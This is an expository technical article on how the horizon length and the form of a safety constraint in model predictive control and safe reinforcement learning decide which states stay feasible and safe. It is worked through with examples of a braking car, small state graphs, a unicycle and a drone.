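# Safety constraints over steps and over trajectories: how horizon length and constraint form decide which states stay safe

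## States, constraints and what it means to stay safe

A controller is a program or device that measures a system at regular intervals and chooses an input for it, such as how hard to brake, how far to open a valve, or how much torque to send to a robot's joint. Many controllers choose by predicting and comparing the motions that different inputs would produce. Where the system can do harm, the designer adds a safety constraint that the predicted motion must meet. The designer has to decide how many future steps the constraint covers, and whether it applies to each step separately or to one quantity calculated from the whole motion. These two choices determine the states from which the controller can find an acceptable plan, and the states from which it will keep finding one for as long as the system runs.

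The subject belongs to both control theory and safe reinforcement learning, which have used the word "feasible" differently. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds constraints. In control theory, a planning problem is feasible if some solution meets its constraints, whereas in safe reinforcement learning the word has mostly described states from which a policy actually stays safe. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reconciles the two uses by distinguishing the state of the system, the constraint the designer writes and the policy that acts.

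### The parts of the problem

The *state* x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment well enough to predict what comes next. The *action* u is the input the controller picks, usually within physical limits. The *dynamics* f give the next state, x′ = f(x, u), and a *policy* π assigns an action to every state. Without random disturbances, a starting state and a policy determine the *trajectory*, which is the whole future sequence of states.

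The *task constraint* is the safety requirement that comes with the job. A function h turns each state into a number, zero or below where the state is acceptable and above zero where it is not. The requirement is then

h(xₜ) ≤ 0 for t = 0, 1, 2, … without end.

Yang and colleagues call this the real-time constraint. The designer cannot change it, and it has no last step, since a car must avoid crashing no matter how long it has been on the road.

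Their simplest test problem is a car heading straight for a stationary obstacle, say a wall. The state consists of the distance d to the wall in metres and the speed v in metres per second. The action is the acceleration a, which lies between −10 m/s² (full braking) and 0 (coasting). With a time step of 0.1 s the dynamics are

d′ = d − 0.1v

v′ = v + 0.1a

and the task constraint is d ≥ 0 at every step, so h(x) = −d. The objective is to brake as little as possible: each step costs a², and the controller minimises the total. Without the constraint the best policy would be never to touch the brake, so whatever safety the car has comes from the constraint alone. The equations also contain a small delay. Braking now lowers the speed at the next step, and the lower speed changes the distance only at the step after that.

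Suppose the car is 3 m from the wall at 10 m/s and brakes at full force from the first moment.

| Step | Distance d (m) | Speed v (m/s) | h(x) = −d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10 | −3.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 9 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 8 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 7 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 6 | 0.4 |

The car starts with three metres to spare and meets the task constraint for the next three steps, but at the fourth it has gone through the wall. Braking more gently would only make it reach the wall faster, so no policy can keep the car safe from this start. Checking the present state or the next one would not reveal the problem.

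### The maximum safe set

To tell a lost state from one that a controller can still save, one has to ask what future the state allows. The *maximum safe set* collects all states from which some policy meets the task constraint forever:

The set X* contains every state x from which some policy π can keep h(xₜ) ≤ 0 for every t ≥ 0, starting at x₀ = x.

X* has several names in the literature, including the viability kernel, the maximal control invariant set and, in the tutorial by Yang and colleagues, the maximum endlessly feasible region. The car at 3 m and 10 m/s is in the set of acceptable states but outside X*.

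The second name comes from control theory, where a set is *control invariant* if every state in it has an action that keeps the next state in the set. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, proved that the maximum safe set X* is the largest control invariant set of acceptable states. To see that X* is control invariant, take a state in X* and a policy that keeps it safe forever. The same policy also keeps the next state safe forever, so the next state is in X* too. To see that X* is the largest such set, take any other control invariant set of acceptable states. From each of its states, the controller can stay inside the set forever, so each of those states is safe and belongs to X*.

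X* is therefore the standard for judging every design. No controller can keep the system safe from a state outside X*, and the most a constraint can do is make all of X* usable. A constraint that is too strict rules out states from which the system could have stayed safe. If the constraint is too loose, the controller can use up the room it needs to brake, and the system can leave X* while still passing every check.

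In principle, a computer can find X* by elimination. It starts with all acceptable states, deletes each one from which no action leads to a state still on the list, and repeats until no more can be deleted. After n rounds, the list holds exactly the states from which the system can stay acceptable for n more steps. *Recursive feasibility*, a set of course notes on predictive control, contains a worked example. Its system is similar to the car, with a position and a speed that must both stay between −1 and 1, and an input that can push either way with a strength of at most 0.25. The acceptable states form a square of area 4. Elimination cuts this area to 3.19, then 2.77, 2.61 and 2.59, where it stops. A violation is therefore unavoidable from about 35 per cent of the acceptable states.

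The car needs no such computation, because if full braking hits the wall, so does every other policy. Few systems have one policy that can be checked in place of all the others. In *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, Grüne writes that even checking whether a given constraint set is control invariant is in general very difficult, and that constructing one that is control invariant is harder still. The standard numerical method divides the state space into a grid, and Yang and colleagues note that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Designers therefore mostly have to work without knowing X*.

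### A finite constraint in place of the infinite one

What they do have is h, and an optimisation program cannot take in a separate inequality for each of infinitely many future steps. So the designer writes a finite substitute, the *planning constraint*:

g(xᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 0, 1, …, n,

where x₀ is the present state and xᵢ the state that the model predicts i steps ahead. The function g may be h itself or something else. Yang and colleagues, who speak of a virtual-time constraint, attach a single condition to it: a present state that satisfies the planning constraint must also satisfy the task constraint. Otherwise the designer is free.

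Two common methods turn a planning constraint into an action. *Model predictive control*, or MPC, plans while the system runs. At each step the controller measures the state, computes the best sequence of actions over a finite horizon, and applies only the first. Reinforcement learning trains a policy beforehand, typically a neural network, that turns each state into an action when the system runs.

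When no sequence of actions meets the planning constraint, the MPC optimiser returns no solution, so the engineer at least knows that something is wrong. A trained network, by contrast, outputs an action in every state, whether or not that action leads to an acceptable state. If it was trained too briefly, it may also break a constraint that another policy could have met. Yang and colleagues therefore trace infeasibility to two causes, a badly solved policy and a badly designed constraint. More training or a better solver fixes only the first.

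Because an MPC controller keeps replanning, the path it plans and the path it takes can differ. Yang and colleagues plot both for the braking car with a prediction horizon of five steps. Each planned path matches the actual one for its first two states, since the car carries out the first planned action. The plans made at the second and third steps then diverge from the car's actual path, because five steps are too few to include the later constraints. From the fourth step on, the planned and actual paths match again because the car is already braking as hard as it can, though it can no longer avoid hitting the wall.

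The *constraint horizon* n is the number of future steps over which the planning constraint applies, and the *objective horizon* N is the number of steps over which the controller adds up cost or reward. Textbook MPC sets them equal, but they can differ. In the car experiments, the MPC controller adds up braking effort over N = 10 steps, while in one variant its constraint covers only the next two steps. The learned policies have an infinite N, with each step counting one per cent less than the one before, but under several of the constraints their n is 1. A long objective horizon therefore does not ensure safety, because the constraint may still cover only one or two steps.

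### Step by step, or over the whole trajectory

The simplest planning constraint, called a *pointwise constraint*, requires the task constraint h(xᵢ) ≤ 0 to hold separately at each predicted step i from 0 to n. For example, a dispatcher might let a refrigerated van leave only if the forecast temperature is below 5 °C at each of the next six hourly readings. One reading that is too warm stops the van, even if the other five are very cold, and the dispatcher does not consider temperatures after the sixth reading.

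A *trajectory constraint* limits one quantity computed from a whole trajectory, such as its worst value, its total cost or the probability that it contains any violation. For example, a monthly phone data allowance sets no daily limit, so heavy use on one day is fine if use during the rest of the month is light.

The two forms are sometimes equivalent. Requiring the worst value of h over n steps to be at most zero is the same as requiring h ≤ 0 at each of those steps. The forms differ when the trajectory constraint limits a total and the allowance is above zero, because low values at some steps can then offset high values at others. They also differ when the trajectory is infinite, because a designer cannot write out infinitely many pointwise constraints but may be able to compute or learn a single number that covers them all.

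A characteristic failure of pointwise constraints is the loss of *recursive feasibility*, the property that a planner with a solution now will have one at every later step. The system in *Recursive feasibility* is a small example. The controller starts at position −1 with speed 1 and plans three steps ahead. With an input limit of 0.3 it runs without trouble, but with a limit of 0.25 the first plan succeeds and the second has no solution. Under the hardest braking this limit allows, the position goes from −1 to −0.1, then 0.55, 0.95 and 1.1. Only the fourth predicted position is out of bounds, so the violation lies one step beyond the first plan and inside the second.

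The planner did not cause this failure. At position −1, the highest speed in the maximal control invariant set is 0.975, and the run began at 1. A constraint horizon one step longer would not have prevented the failure, but it would have left the first problem without a solution, which is useful to know before the run starts. The car experiments include a more troubling failure, in which some trajectories begin inside the maximum safe set and still hit the wall. Full braking from the start would have stopped the car, but under a short constraint the least-effort plan delays braking until it is too late.

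### Where the ideas come from

Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, looked for feedback controllers that keep a system's state in a specified region over a finite horizon, despite disturbances to both the state and its measurements. A year later, Bertsekas asked under what conditions a controller can keep the state in a region forever, for any disturbances within known limits.

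A state may have, for every number n, a plan that stays in the region for n steps, and yet have no policy that stays there forever. In such cases, the set of states that can stay in the region for n steps does not shrink to the maximum safe set as n grows. Bertsekas showed that it does under a compactness condition, which holds, for example, when the dynamics are continuous and the sets of permitted states and actions are closed and bounded. Much practical work meets this condition, but it is still an assumption, and the common view that a long enough horizon is as good as an infinite one depends on it or a similar one.

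The term "viability kernel" comes from viability theory, the mathematics of systems that must stay within given limits. MPC developed separately, and Grüne traces its first description to a 1963 paper by Propoi. Computers were too slow for it then, and the method caught on in the 1970s in chemical plants, where processes change slowly enough to leave time for the calculation.

Kerrigan's Cambridge thesis, *Robust constraint satisfaction* (2000), brought the two lines together. It starts from the principle that a system can satisfy its constraints for all time if and only if its initial state lies in an invariant set, then examines how the choice of horizons and constraints changes the set of states from which an MPC controller has a solution. Grüne credits the thesis with one of the few tests for recursive feasibility that need no specially designed final constraint. If the feasible set stops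 changing as the horizon grows beyond some length, the controller is recursively feasible at that length. He adds that this condition is also difficult to verify. The tutorial by Yang and colleagues extends the question to policies that are not produced by an optimiser. It includes a containment theorem showing that loosening a constraint that is no stricter than the task constraint never shrinks the set of states from which planning can begin and never enlarges the set of states that stay safe for good.

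## Why a weaker or shorter constraint leaves fewer states safe for good

A looser constraint can leave fewer states safe for good because some of the extra plans it allows lead to states with no acceptable plan. Yang and colleagues prove this using two regions, one of states that have an acceptable plan now and one of states that will always have one.

### Feasible now and feasible forever

Take any planning constraint and any state x. A policy is *permitted* at x if the trajectory it produces from x meets the constraint, and Π(x) denotes the set of all permitted policies there. The *initially feasible region* I then has a short definition:

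x is in I if Π(x) contains at least one policy.

Membership in I concerns only the present step. If the planning constraint covers only the next step, the braking car at 3 m and 10 m/s belongs to I, even though no policy can keep it safe.

The *endlessly feasible region* E leaves such states out. A controller that starts at x₀ chooses a permitted policy, applies it for one step, arrives at x₁, chooses again, and carries on in this way. Hence the definition:

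x₀ is in E if x₀, x₁, x₂, … all lie in I for every possible choice of π₀ from Π(x₀), π₁ from Π(x₁), π₂ from Π(x₂), and so on without end.

A state belongs to E only if every permitted policy keeps the system safe from there. One safe policy is not enough, because the constraint only determines which policies are permitted, and the controller then picks the permitted policy that scores best on its objective. If an engineer later changes the objective, say to save fuel instead of time, the controller may pick a different permitted policy. A state in E keeps its guarantee through any such change, because E depends only on the dynamics and the constraint. Korda, Gondhalekar and colleagues make the same point in *Strongly Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2011) about a planning problem where random disturbances may break a constraint with some small, fixed probability. The feasibility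 properties they study do not depend on the cost function.

The guarantee has a price. E can leave out a state from which the controller in use would never have got into trouble, merely because some other permitted choice leads there. Where the policy is known, two further regions give a more exact description:

I(π) contains the states at which π is permitted.

E(π) contains the states from which π is permitted now and at every later state on its own trajectory.

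Both regions apply even when π is a poor policy or was not designed to meet the constraint, so π can be a half-trained neural network.

The one condition on every planning constraint is that it may accept a present state only if h(x) ≤ 0 there. A trajectory that never leaves I therefore never breaks the task constraint, so E and E(π) always lie inside the maximum safe set X*. Yang and colleagues define X* as the union of the regions E over all possible planning constraints, and then prove that it equals the set of states that some policy can keep safe forever. The argument above shows that every state in X* can be kept safe forever. Conversely, if the designer uses the task constraint itself as the planning constraint, E contains every state that some policy can keep safe forever.

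### Recursive and strong feasibility

Control engineers had already encountered the difference between one permitted choice and all permitted choices. Recursive feasibility is usually a guarantee about the solution that the optimiser returns. For example, a theorem in *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) assumes that the sequence applied at each step minimises the cost. If π* is the policy that always applies the optimiser's choice, such a theorem establishes that I = E(π*).

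An optimiser with a time limit may have to stop before it reaches the minimum. *Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control* (2019) describes a method that splits the planning problem into parts that can be solved in parallel, and shows that recursive feasibility holds even when the resulting plan is not optimal. This result needs the extra assumption that the set of acceptable states is itself control invariant under any disturbance within known bounds. That is a strong assumption, and the braking car does not meet it even without disturbances, since at 0.3 m and 7 m/s every action takes it through the wall.

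*Strong feasibility* does not depend on the optimum. A planning problem is strongly feasible if, from every state where it has a solution, it continues to have solutions under any sequence of feasible inputs and any disturbance the model allows. Without disturbances, this is equivalent to I = E. Gondhalekar and Imura, in *Least restrictive move-blocking model predictive control* (2008), cite Kerrigan's thesis for the idea, and Korda and colleagues define it formally.

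Every strongly feasible problem is also recursively feasible, but a recursively feasible problem may not be strongly feasible, because its cost function may steer the planner away from permitted actions that would leave it with no feasible plan. Strong feasibility either holds or fails for a whole planning problem, whereas every problem has a region E, which contains whatever states the constraint protects even when strong feasibility fails. None of these properties implies that the system reaches its target. *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* notes that the optimisation can stay solvable at every step without the system ever approaching the target.

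### The containment theorem

Constraint 1 is *weaker* than constraint 2 if, from every state, every policy that satisfies constraint 2 also satisfies constraint 1. Under this definition, identical constraints are weaker than each other. A shorter pointwise constraint is weaker than a longer one, because a policy that keeps h ≤ 0 for five steps also keeps it for the first three. Every pointwise constraint is weaker than the task constraint, which covers all steps.

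Now let constraint 1 be weaker than constraint 2, and constraint 2 weaker than the task constraint. Yang and colleagues prove that

E₁ ⊆ E₂ ⊆ X* ⊆ I₂ ⊆ I₁,

where A ⊆ B means that every state in A is also in B. The maximum safe set sits in the middle, with the endlessly feasible regions inside it and the initially feasible regions around it. A designer who weakens the constraint pushes the two further apart, or at best leaves them where they were. More states have a plan to start with, and fewer of them come with a guarantee that a plan will always exist.

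The right half of the chain is easier to prove. From any state in X*, some policy meets the task constraint forever. That policy also satisfies constraint 2, which is weaker than the task constraint, so the state is in I₂. Constraint 1 permits every policy that constraint 2 permits, so I₂ lies in I₁.

The left half requires a lemma: a permitted action from a state in E always leads to another state in E. Suppose a permitted action took the system from x₀ in E to x₁ outside E. Then either x₁ is outside I, or some sequence of permitted actions from x₁ eventually leaves I. Either way, there is a sequence of permitted actions from x₀ that leaves I, which is impossible because x₀ is in E.

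Let x₀ be any state in E₁. Every endlessly feasible region lies in X*, so x₀ is in X* and hence in I₂, by the right half of the chain. Constraint 2 therefore permits at least one policy at x₀. Constraint 1 also permits any such policy, so by the lemma the next state x₁ is again in E₁, whichever one the controller picks. The same reasoning applies at every later state. Under constraint 2 the system therefore never leaves E₁, and since E₁ lies in I₂, it always has a permitted policy. By definition, x₀ then belongs to E₂. We already know that E₂ lies in X*, which completes the chain.

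A weaker constraint permits more policies, which affects I and E differently. A state is in I if at least one permitted policy is good, so adding policies never removes it. But E requires every permitted policy to be good, so a state can drop out of E when a weaker constraint adds a policy that isn't.

### An example with four states

A system with four states illustrates the theorem. From A it can only return to A. From B it can go to A or C. From C it can only go to F, the failure state, which is the only state the task constraint forbids. The maximum safe set consists of A and B, since the controller can move from B to A and stay there, while C leads only to F. The designer imposes the task constraint on the present state and the next n states.

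| Constraint horizon n | Permitted moves from B | Initially feasible region I | Endlessly feasible region E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | to A or C | A, B, C | A |
| 1 | to A or C | A, B | A |
| 2 | to A | A, B | A, B |

With n = 0, the constraint checks only the present state and accepts even C. With n = 1, it rejects C, because the only next state is F. The initially feasible region is now exactly the maximum safe set, but the constraint still permits the move from B to C, because the one-step forecast from B ends at C, which is itself an acceptable state. Once in C, the controller has no permitted policy left. With n = 2, the forecast from B through C reaches F, so the constraint rules out the move, and every permitted choice then keeps the system safe.

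When n = 1, the planner's move from B depends on the objective. If the objective favors A over C, the planner goes to A and never meets a problem it cannot solve, so it is recursively feasible but not strongly feasible. If the objective is changed to favor C, the planner goes to C under the same constraint and eventually meets a problem it cannot solve. B therefore lies outside E even though the planner may never fail from there, and tests with the first objective would not reveal the failure under the second.

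The three rows also show how to find E in a finite system. The procedure starts with the states in I, deletes each one from which *some* permitted move leaves the list, and repeats until nothing changes. The procedure for finding the maximum safe set deletes a state only if *every* action leaves the list. At n = 1, the procedure for E deletes B because of the move to C, while the procedure for the maximum safe set keeps B because of the move to A.

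A policy that is acceptable for n steps from the current state is acceptable for at least n − 1 steps from the next one. So if the initially feasible regions for n − 1 and n are the same, every permitted move from a state in that region ends in the region again, and E = I at horizon n. In the graph, the regions for n = 1 and n = 2 are the same, so this guarantee holds from n = 2 onwards. It does not yet hold at n = 1, the first horizon with the right region, because the region for n = 0 is larger.

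### Constraints stricter than the task

Strengthening a weak constraint never shrinks E. Yang and colleagues warn in a remark that once the constraint is stronger than the task constraint, further strengthening can shrink E and then enlarge it again. Every tightening still shrinks I or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a system has three states, P, Q and R, all of them safe. From P it can stay or move to Q, from Q it can only move to R, and from R it can only stay. The task constraint forbids nothing, so any restriction makes the planning constraint stricter than the task constraint.

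| Forbidden at the next step | Initially feasible region I | Endlessly feasible region E |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | P, Q, R | P, Q, R |
| R | P | no state |
| Q and R | P | P |

When the planning constraint forbids R, the states Q and R have no permitted policy, because both lead only to R. P has two permitted moves, but one leads to Q, where the planner is stuck. So no state is endlessly feasible, even though nothing can go wrong in this system. If the designer also forbids Q, the move from P to Q is no longer permitted, and P becomes endlessly feasible again.

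Yang and colleagues' explanation is that a stricter constraint permits only some of the policies that a milder one permits. Showing that these policies all keep the problem solvable doesn't show that the rest do. The theorem's proof avoided this difficulty by using X*, which guaranteed that constraint 2 permitted a policy wherever E₁ needed one. If constraint 2 is stricter than the task constraint, X* may contain states where constraint 2 permits no policy, so the argument no longer works.

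The example also shows that a planner can fail to find a solution for two different reasons. The optimiser has no solution at C in the four-state graph because the system is about to fail, and none at Q because the designer forbade a harmless state. A program that responds to every infeasible problem with an emergency stop would treat both cases alike, even though some other action would have been safe only at Q.

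Many constraints in use are neither weaker nor stricter than the task constraint, and the theorem does not rank them. Suppose a designer requires only that the next state lie in a control invariant set S that is smaller than X*. This requirement is not stricter than the task constraint, because a policy can meet it and still cause a crash three steps later. It is not weaker either, because a policy can go outside S and stay safe forever. Barrier constraints with cautious settings are an example, and they can exclude states that a different controller would keep safe.

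### What the regions imply for one particular policy

An engineer usually wants to know from which states one particular controller will be safe, which is a question about E(π). Yang and colleagues prove that for any policy π and any planning constraint,

E(π) ⊆ I(π) ⊆ I and E(π) ⊆ X*.

These are upper limits. There is also a lower limit, but only if π is permitted wherever any policy is, so that I(π) = I. In that case, E(π) contains E. Because π is permitted throughout I, following it from a state in E is one of the sequences of choices that the definition of E covers. The trajectory therefore never leaves I, and π remains permitted at every step.

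The condition matters because E guarantees safety only for controllers that obey the constraint. Suppose a policy in the four-state graph with n = 2 moves from B to C even though the constraint forbids it. The constraint permits this policy only at A, so E(π) contains only A, while E contains both A and B. Networks often behave like this early in training, so a large E does not ensure their safety.

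An optimal policy π* does meet the condition, because it solves the planning problem wherever a solution exists. Yang and colleagues therefore obtain a corollary that brackets its endlessly feasible region from both sides:

E ⊆ E(π*) ⊆ I and E(π*) ⊆ X*.

The graph shows that E(π*) can equal either bound. At n = 1, E contains only A, and I contains A and B. E(π*) equals I with the first set of costs and E with the costs swapped, so the constraint alone does not determine E(π*).

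### Make the two regions equal, then make them large

If E and I are the same region, the corollary implies that E(π*) is that region too. If the region is also X*, the optimal policy keeps safe every state that any policy could. Yang and colleagues conclude that the designer should first choose a form of constraint for which E = I, and then make I as large as possible, ideally equal to X*. Korda and colleagues have the same aim in defining a *least restrictive* problem. Such a problem is strongly feasible, and its feasible set contains every starting state from which some policy within the input limits could meet the constraint forever.

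The two parts come in this order for a practical reason. A designer can show that a state is in I by finding a single permitted policy, which an optimiser can search for, whereas showing that it is in E would require checking every permitted policy at every future step. Once a proof shows that the two regions are the same, the designer can work with I alone.

If E = I, then I must lie inside X*, and every state in I must have an action that keeps the next state in I. Yang and colleagues list these as necessary conditions, but the graph at n = 1 shows that together they are not sufficient to prove E = I. There, I is exactly X* and both of its states have a move that stays in I, but B also has a permitted move that leaves I. A designer can check the first condition without knowing X* by proving that one particular policy stays permitted forever from every state in I, since E(π) never extends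 beyond X*. Where there are too many states to test, the proof has to rely on the form of the constraint.

Yang and colleagues give two examples of constraints for which E = I. The first requires h ≤ 0 at every future step. A policy that satisfies this from the present state also satisfies it from the next, so the planning problem always remains feasible. The second requires h(x₀) ≤ 0 now and a next state x₁ in X*. It covers only one future step and is weaker than the task constraint, yet both E and I equal X*. The containments in the theorem allow equality, so a weak constraint still keeps all of X* safe if it forbids every step out of X*. Neither constraint is usually practical, since the first requires infinitely many inequalities and the second requires a description of X*.

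Both parts of the rule can be carried out when X* is available, as it often is for small linear systems. Gondhalekar and Imura did so for an object that moves along a line, with position and speed each limited to between −2 and 2, a push of at most 1 in either direction, and time steps of 0.2 s. The acceptable states form a square of area 16, and X* covers 13.34 of it. Their planner planned 50 steps ahead. To save computing time, it used *move-blocking*, which holds the planned input constant over several predicted steps. In the version they tested, the planner chose the first input freely and one common value for the other 49, so it had to find two numbers instead of 50.

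Move-blocking restricts the plans, so some states that a full planner could handle no longer have a plan. Gondhalekar and Imura first made the problem strongly feasible by requiring the first predicted state to lie in the largest set within which the restricted planner can always continue. This made the two regions equal but small, each with an area of 8.65, about 65 per cent of X*. They then required the first predicted state to lie in X* and relaxed the limits on later predicted states by the smallest amount that gave every corner of X* a plan. Both regions grew to the full area of X*, 13.34.

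Here a weaker constraint enlarged the region that stays safe. This is consistent with the theorem, because the original problem excluded part of X* and so was not weaker than the task constraint. The relaxation did not put the object at risk, because the controller applies only the first planned input, and a later state that breaks the limits is only a prediction. The requirement on the first predicted state is enough to ensure safety, and the later requirements affect only performance. Averaged over the region, the relaxed planner's running cost was about 14 per cent above that of the full planner. A variant that planned only corrections to a standard feedback law covered the same region with no measurable increase in that cost.

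## Lengthening a step-by-step constraint

Gondhalekar and Imura could write X* into their planner because their system was small enough to compute X*. A designer without X* can still strengthen a pointwise constraint by making it cover more steps. By the containment theorem, a longer constraint keeps every permanently safe state and adds no state that had no plan before. The theorem does not give the number of steps needed, and for some systems no finite number is enough.

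### The states that can stay safe for n steps

Let C(n) be the set of states from which some sequence of actions keeps h ≤ 0 now and for the next n steps. This is the initially feasible region of a pointwise constraint with horizon n. Written as a recursion, the elimination procedure for X* produces these sets in turn:

C(0) contains every state x with h(x) ≤ 0.

C(n + 1) contains every state x in C(0) that has an action u with f(x, u) in C(n).

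Each set lies inside the one before it, because a plan that lasts n + 1 steps also lasts n steps. X* lies inside all of them.

Suppose one round of the recursion removes nothing, so that C(n − 1) = C(n). Every later round then starts from the same set and also removes nothing. Each state in C(n) has an action that leads into C(n − 1), which equals C(n), so C(n) is control invariant. It therefore lies in X*, and since X* also lies in C(n), the two sets are equal.

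The same equality also gives E = I at horizon n, as in the four-state example. A constraint of that length therefore keeps every state in X* safe and accepts no state outside X*.

Kerrigan and Maciejowski call X* *finitely determined* when the recursion reaches it after finitely many rounds. Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann give an example in *Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*. Their linear system rotates the state and pushes it outwards, while both of the state's coordinates must stay between −1 and 1. The sets stop changing at three steps, so a planner with a horizon of four or more steps never runs out of plans.

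Other systems get close to X* without ever reaching it. *Recursive feasibility* runs the recursion on the system

x₁′ = 1.5x₁ + u

x₂′ = x₁ − 1.5x₂

with both coordinates between −10 and 10 and the input between −5 and 5. The acceptable states cover an area of 400. The first three rounds cut this to 250, 200 and 148, ten rounds leave 69.4, and twenty leave 64.09. The program stops after 46 rounds, when the change in area falls below a preset tolerance.

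The exact X* is a parallelogram of area 64, in which neither x₂ nor x₁ − 1.5x₂ exceeds 4 in absolute value. The program returns almost the same shape, with bounds of about 4.0000001. An error of that size in x₂ grows by half at every step, so a state in the extra sliver breaks the limits after about forty steps. This does not matter for most purposes, but every finite horizon for this system accepts a few states that will eventually break the limits.

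### How many steps the braking car needs

At full braking the car loses 1 m/s per step. Starting at 10 m/s it covers 1.0 m in the first step, 0.9 m in the second, 0.8 m in the third, and so on. The least distance from which it can pass an n-step check is the sum of the first n of these numbers. For a whole-number speed v and n no greater than v, this is

0.1 × (nv − n(n − 1)/2) metres.

Once n reaches v, the car stops within the horizon, and further steps add nothing to the sum. The sum is then 0.05v(v + 1), or 5.5 m at 10 m/s.

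| Constraint horizon n | Least distance that passes at 10 m/s | Highest speed at which the stopping rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 m | 0 m/s |
| 2 | 1.9 m | 1 m/s |
| 5 | 4.0 m | 4 m/s |
| 8 | 5.2 m | 7 m/s |
| 10 | 5.5 m | 9 m/s |
| 11 | 5.5 m | 10 m/s |

The last column comes from comparing C(n − 1) with C(n), which agree at a given speed v once n − 1 is at least v. The car can only coast or brake, so its speed never rises, and the designer can apply this rule to all speeds up to a chosen limit. A car limited to 10 m/s needs 11 steps, and one limited to 30 m/s needs 31. Without a speed limit, the sets keep changing as n grows, because faster cars need longer checks.

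A ten-step constraint gives the right region at 10 m/s but does not protect all of it. Suppose a car is 6.4 m from the wall at 10 m/s. If it coasts for one step and then brakes fully, it reaches the wall exactly at the tenth step, moving at 1 m/s, so the ten-step check permits this plan. But after the first step the car is 5.4 m from the wall at 10 m/s and needs 5.5 m to stop. A planner rewarded for keeping up its speed could choose this plan and find no solution one step later. An eleven-step constraint rules out the plan whatever the objective.

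Yang and colleagues draw the boundary of X* at v²/20, the stopping distance of a car that brakes in continuous time, which is 5.0 m at 10 m/s. In their own update rule, braking affects the distance one step late, so the stopping distance is 5.5 m. The difference is v/20 metres, half the distance the car covers in one time step. A car at 5.2 m and 10 m/s is therefore on the safe side of their boundary but hits the wall in their model even under full braking. The error moves the boundary slightly and does not affect how the different horizons compare.

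### Three runs from ten metres

Suppose the car starts 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s. The planner minimises the sum of a² over ten predicted steps, as in the tutorial. Coasting adds nothing to this sum, so the planner brakes only if the car would otherwise be beyond the wall at a step the constraint covers.

With n = 2, the car coasts through 9, 8, 7 and 6 m. At 6 m it could still stop if it braked immediately, but the planner checks only two steps ahead, where the car would be at 4 m and still short of the wall, so it coasts. At 5 m, five steps into the run, no policy can prevent a crash, yet the optimiser returns a valid plan at 5, 4, 3 and 2 m. It first reports that no solution exists at step 9, when the car is 1 m from the wall and still at full speed.

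The first infeasibility report comes four steps, or 0.4 s, after the loss of recoverability. Full braking from 5 m would slow the car to 3 m/s by the time it reached the wall, while full braking from 1 m would slow it only to 9 m/s. An engineer who relies on that report to trigger an emergency stop gets the signal when most of the braking distance is gone.

With n = 5 the car also coasts past 6 m, because the five-step forecast from there ends 1 m short of the wall. At 4 m the only plan left is full braking, which just reaches the wall at the fifth predicted step. The car brakes, and one step later, at 3 m and 9 m/s, the planner has no solution.

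With n = 10, the car coasts for one step. The planner starts to brake 9 m from the wall at about 3.2 m/s², increases the braking to 7.8 m/s² by the time the car is 5.3 m away, and then eases off. The car comes to rest after about 2.6 s, touching the wall.

| Constraint horizon n | First state from which no policy can stop | First state with no permitted plan | Speed at the wall with full braking from then on |
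|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 m, 10 m/s (step 5) | 1 m, 10 m/s (step 9) | 9 m/s |
| 5 | 5 m, 10 m/s (step 5) | 3 m, 9 m/s (step 7) | 5 m/s |
| 10 | none | none | 0 m/s |

The task constraint allows d = 0, and the objective does not reward leaving a gap. A designer who wants a gap has to write it into h.

### Experiments with the car and a unicycle

Yang and colleagues tested pointwise constraints of different lengths on the same car. They solved each planning problem with IPOPT, a standard nonlinear optimiser, and ran the controller from every state on their chart to see whether it stayed feasible. Short constraints led to crashes from inside X*. They also accepted many states outside it, because the collision lay beyond the last predicted step. As the horizon grew, the region that stayed safe expanded and the initially feasible region shrank. At n = 10, both nearly matched X*.

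These runs map E(π*), which can be larger than E. For example, at n = 10, the least-effort planner stops the car from 6.4 m and 10 m/s. It brakes at once because early braking lowers the speed for longer and so takes less effort. The state is still outside E because of the plan that coasts first.

The second task has no such simple stopping formula. A unicycle moves in a plane and must stay at least 0.5 m from the centre of an obstacle. Its state is its position, speed and heading. It can speed up or slow down at up to 1 m/s² and turn at up to 45 degrees per second, and it earns reward for forward progress. The charts show results for a unicycle that starts at 1 m/s, heading straight ahead. Short horizons again led to collisions, and longer ones enlarged the safe region and brought the initially feasible region closer to it.

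The horizon a unicycle needs depends on the speeds it reaches while pursuing its objective. At maximum braking, it takes ten steps of 0.1 s to stop from 1 m/s, and each additional 0.1 m/s adds another step. Steering can shorten the manoeuvre, but because a reward for progress encourages acceleration, a horizon that is long enough for the starting speed may be too short a few seconds later.

### When every finite horizon accepts a lost state

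In the examples so far, a long enough horizon exposes any lost state, but this is not always the case. One counterexample is a drone on a charging pad that must take off at the next step. Before take-off it may load any whole number k of battery units, with no upper limit. It uses one unit per step in the air and crashes when the charge reaches zero.

The drone can pass a check of any finite number of steps n by loading n units. But no choice of k lets it fly forever, so the pad is outside X*. Each round of the recursion removes the drones in the air with the least charge left, so the sets C(n) keep shrinking and the stopping rule never applies. The limit of the recursion is too large because the pad remains in every C(n).

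Bertsekas's compactness condition excludes such cases. Take a state x that belongs to every C(n), and let A(n) be the set of actions that lead from x into C(n). None of these sets is empty, and each contains the next. If they are also *compact*, which for actions described by lists of numbers means closed and bounded, then at least one action belongs to all of them. That action leads to a state also in every C(n). The intersection of all the C(n) is therefore control invariant, so it equals X*.

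For the drone, A(n) is the set of loads greater than n. These sets are nested, but no load belongs to all of them, because they are unbounded. A battery with room for K units fixes this, because the pad then fails the check at n = K + 1.

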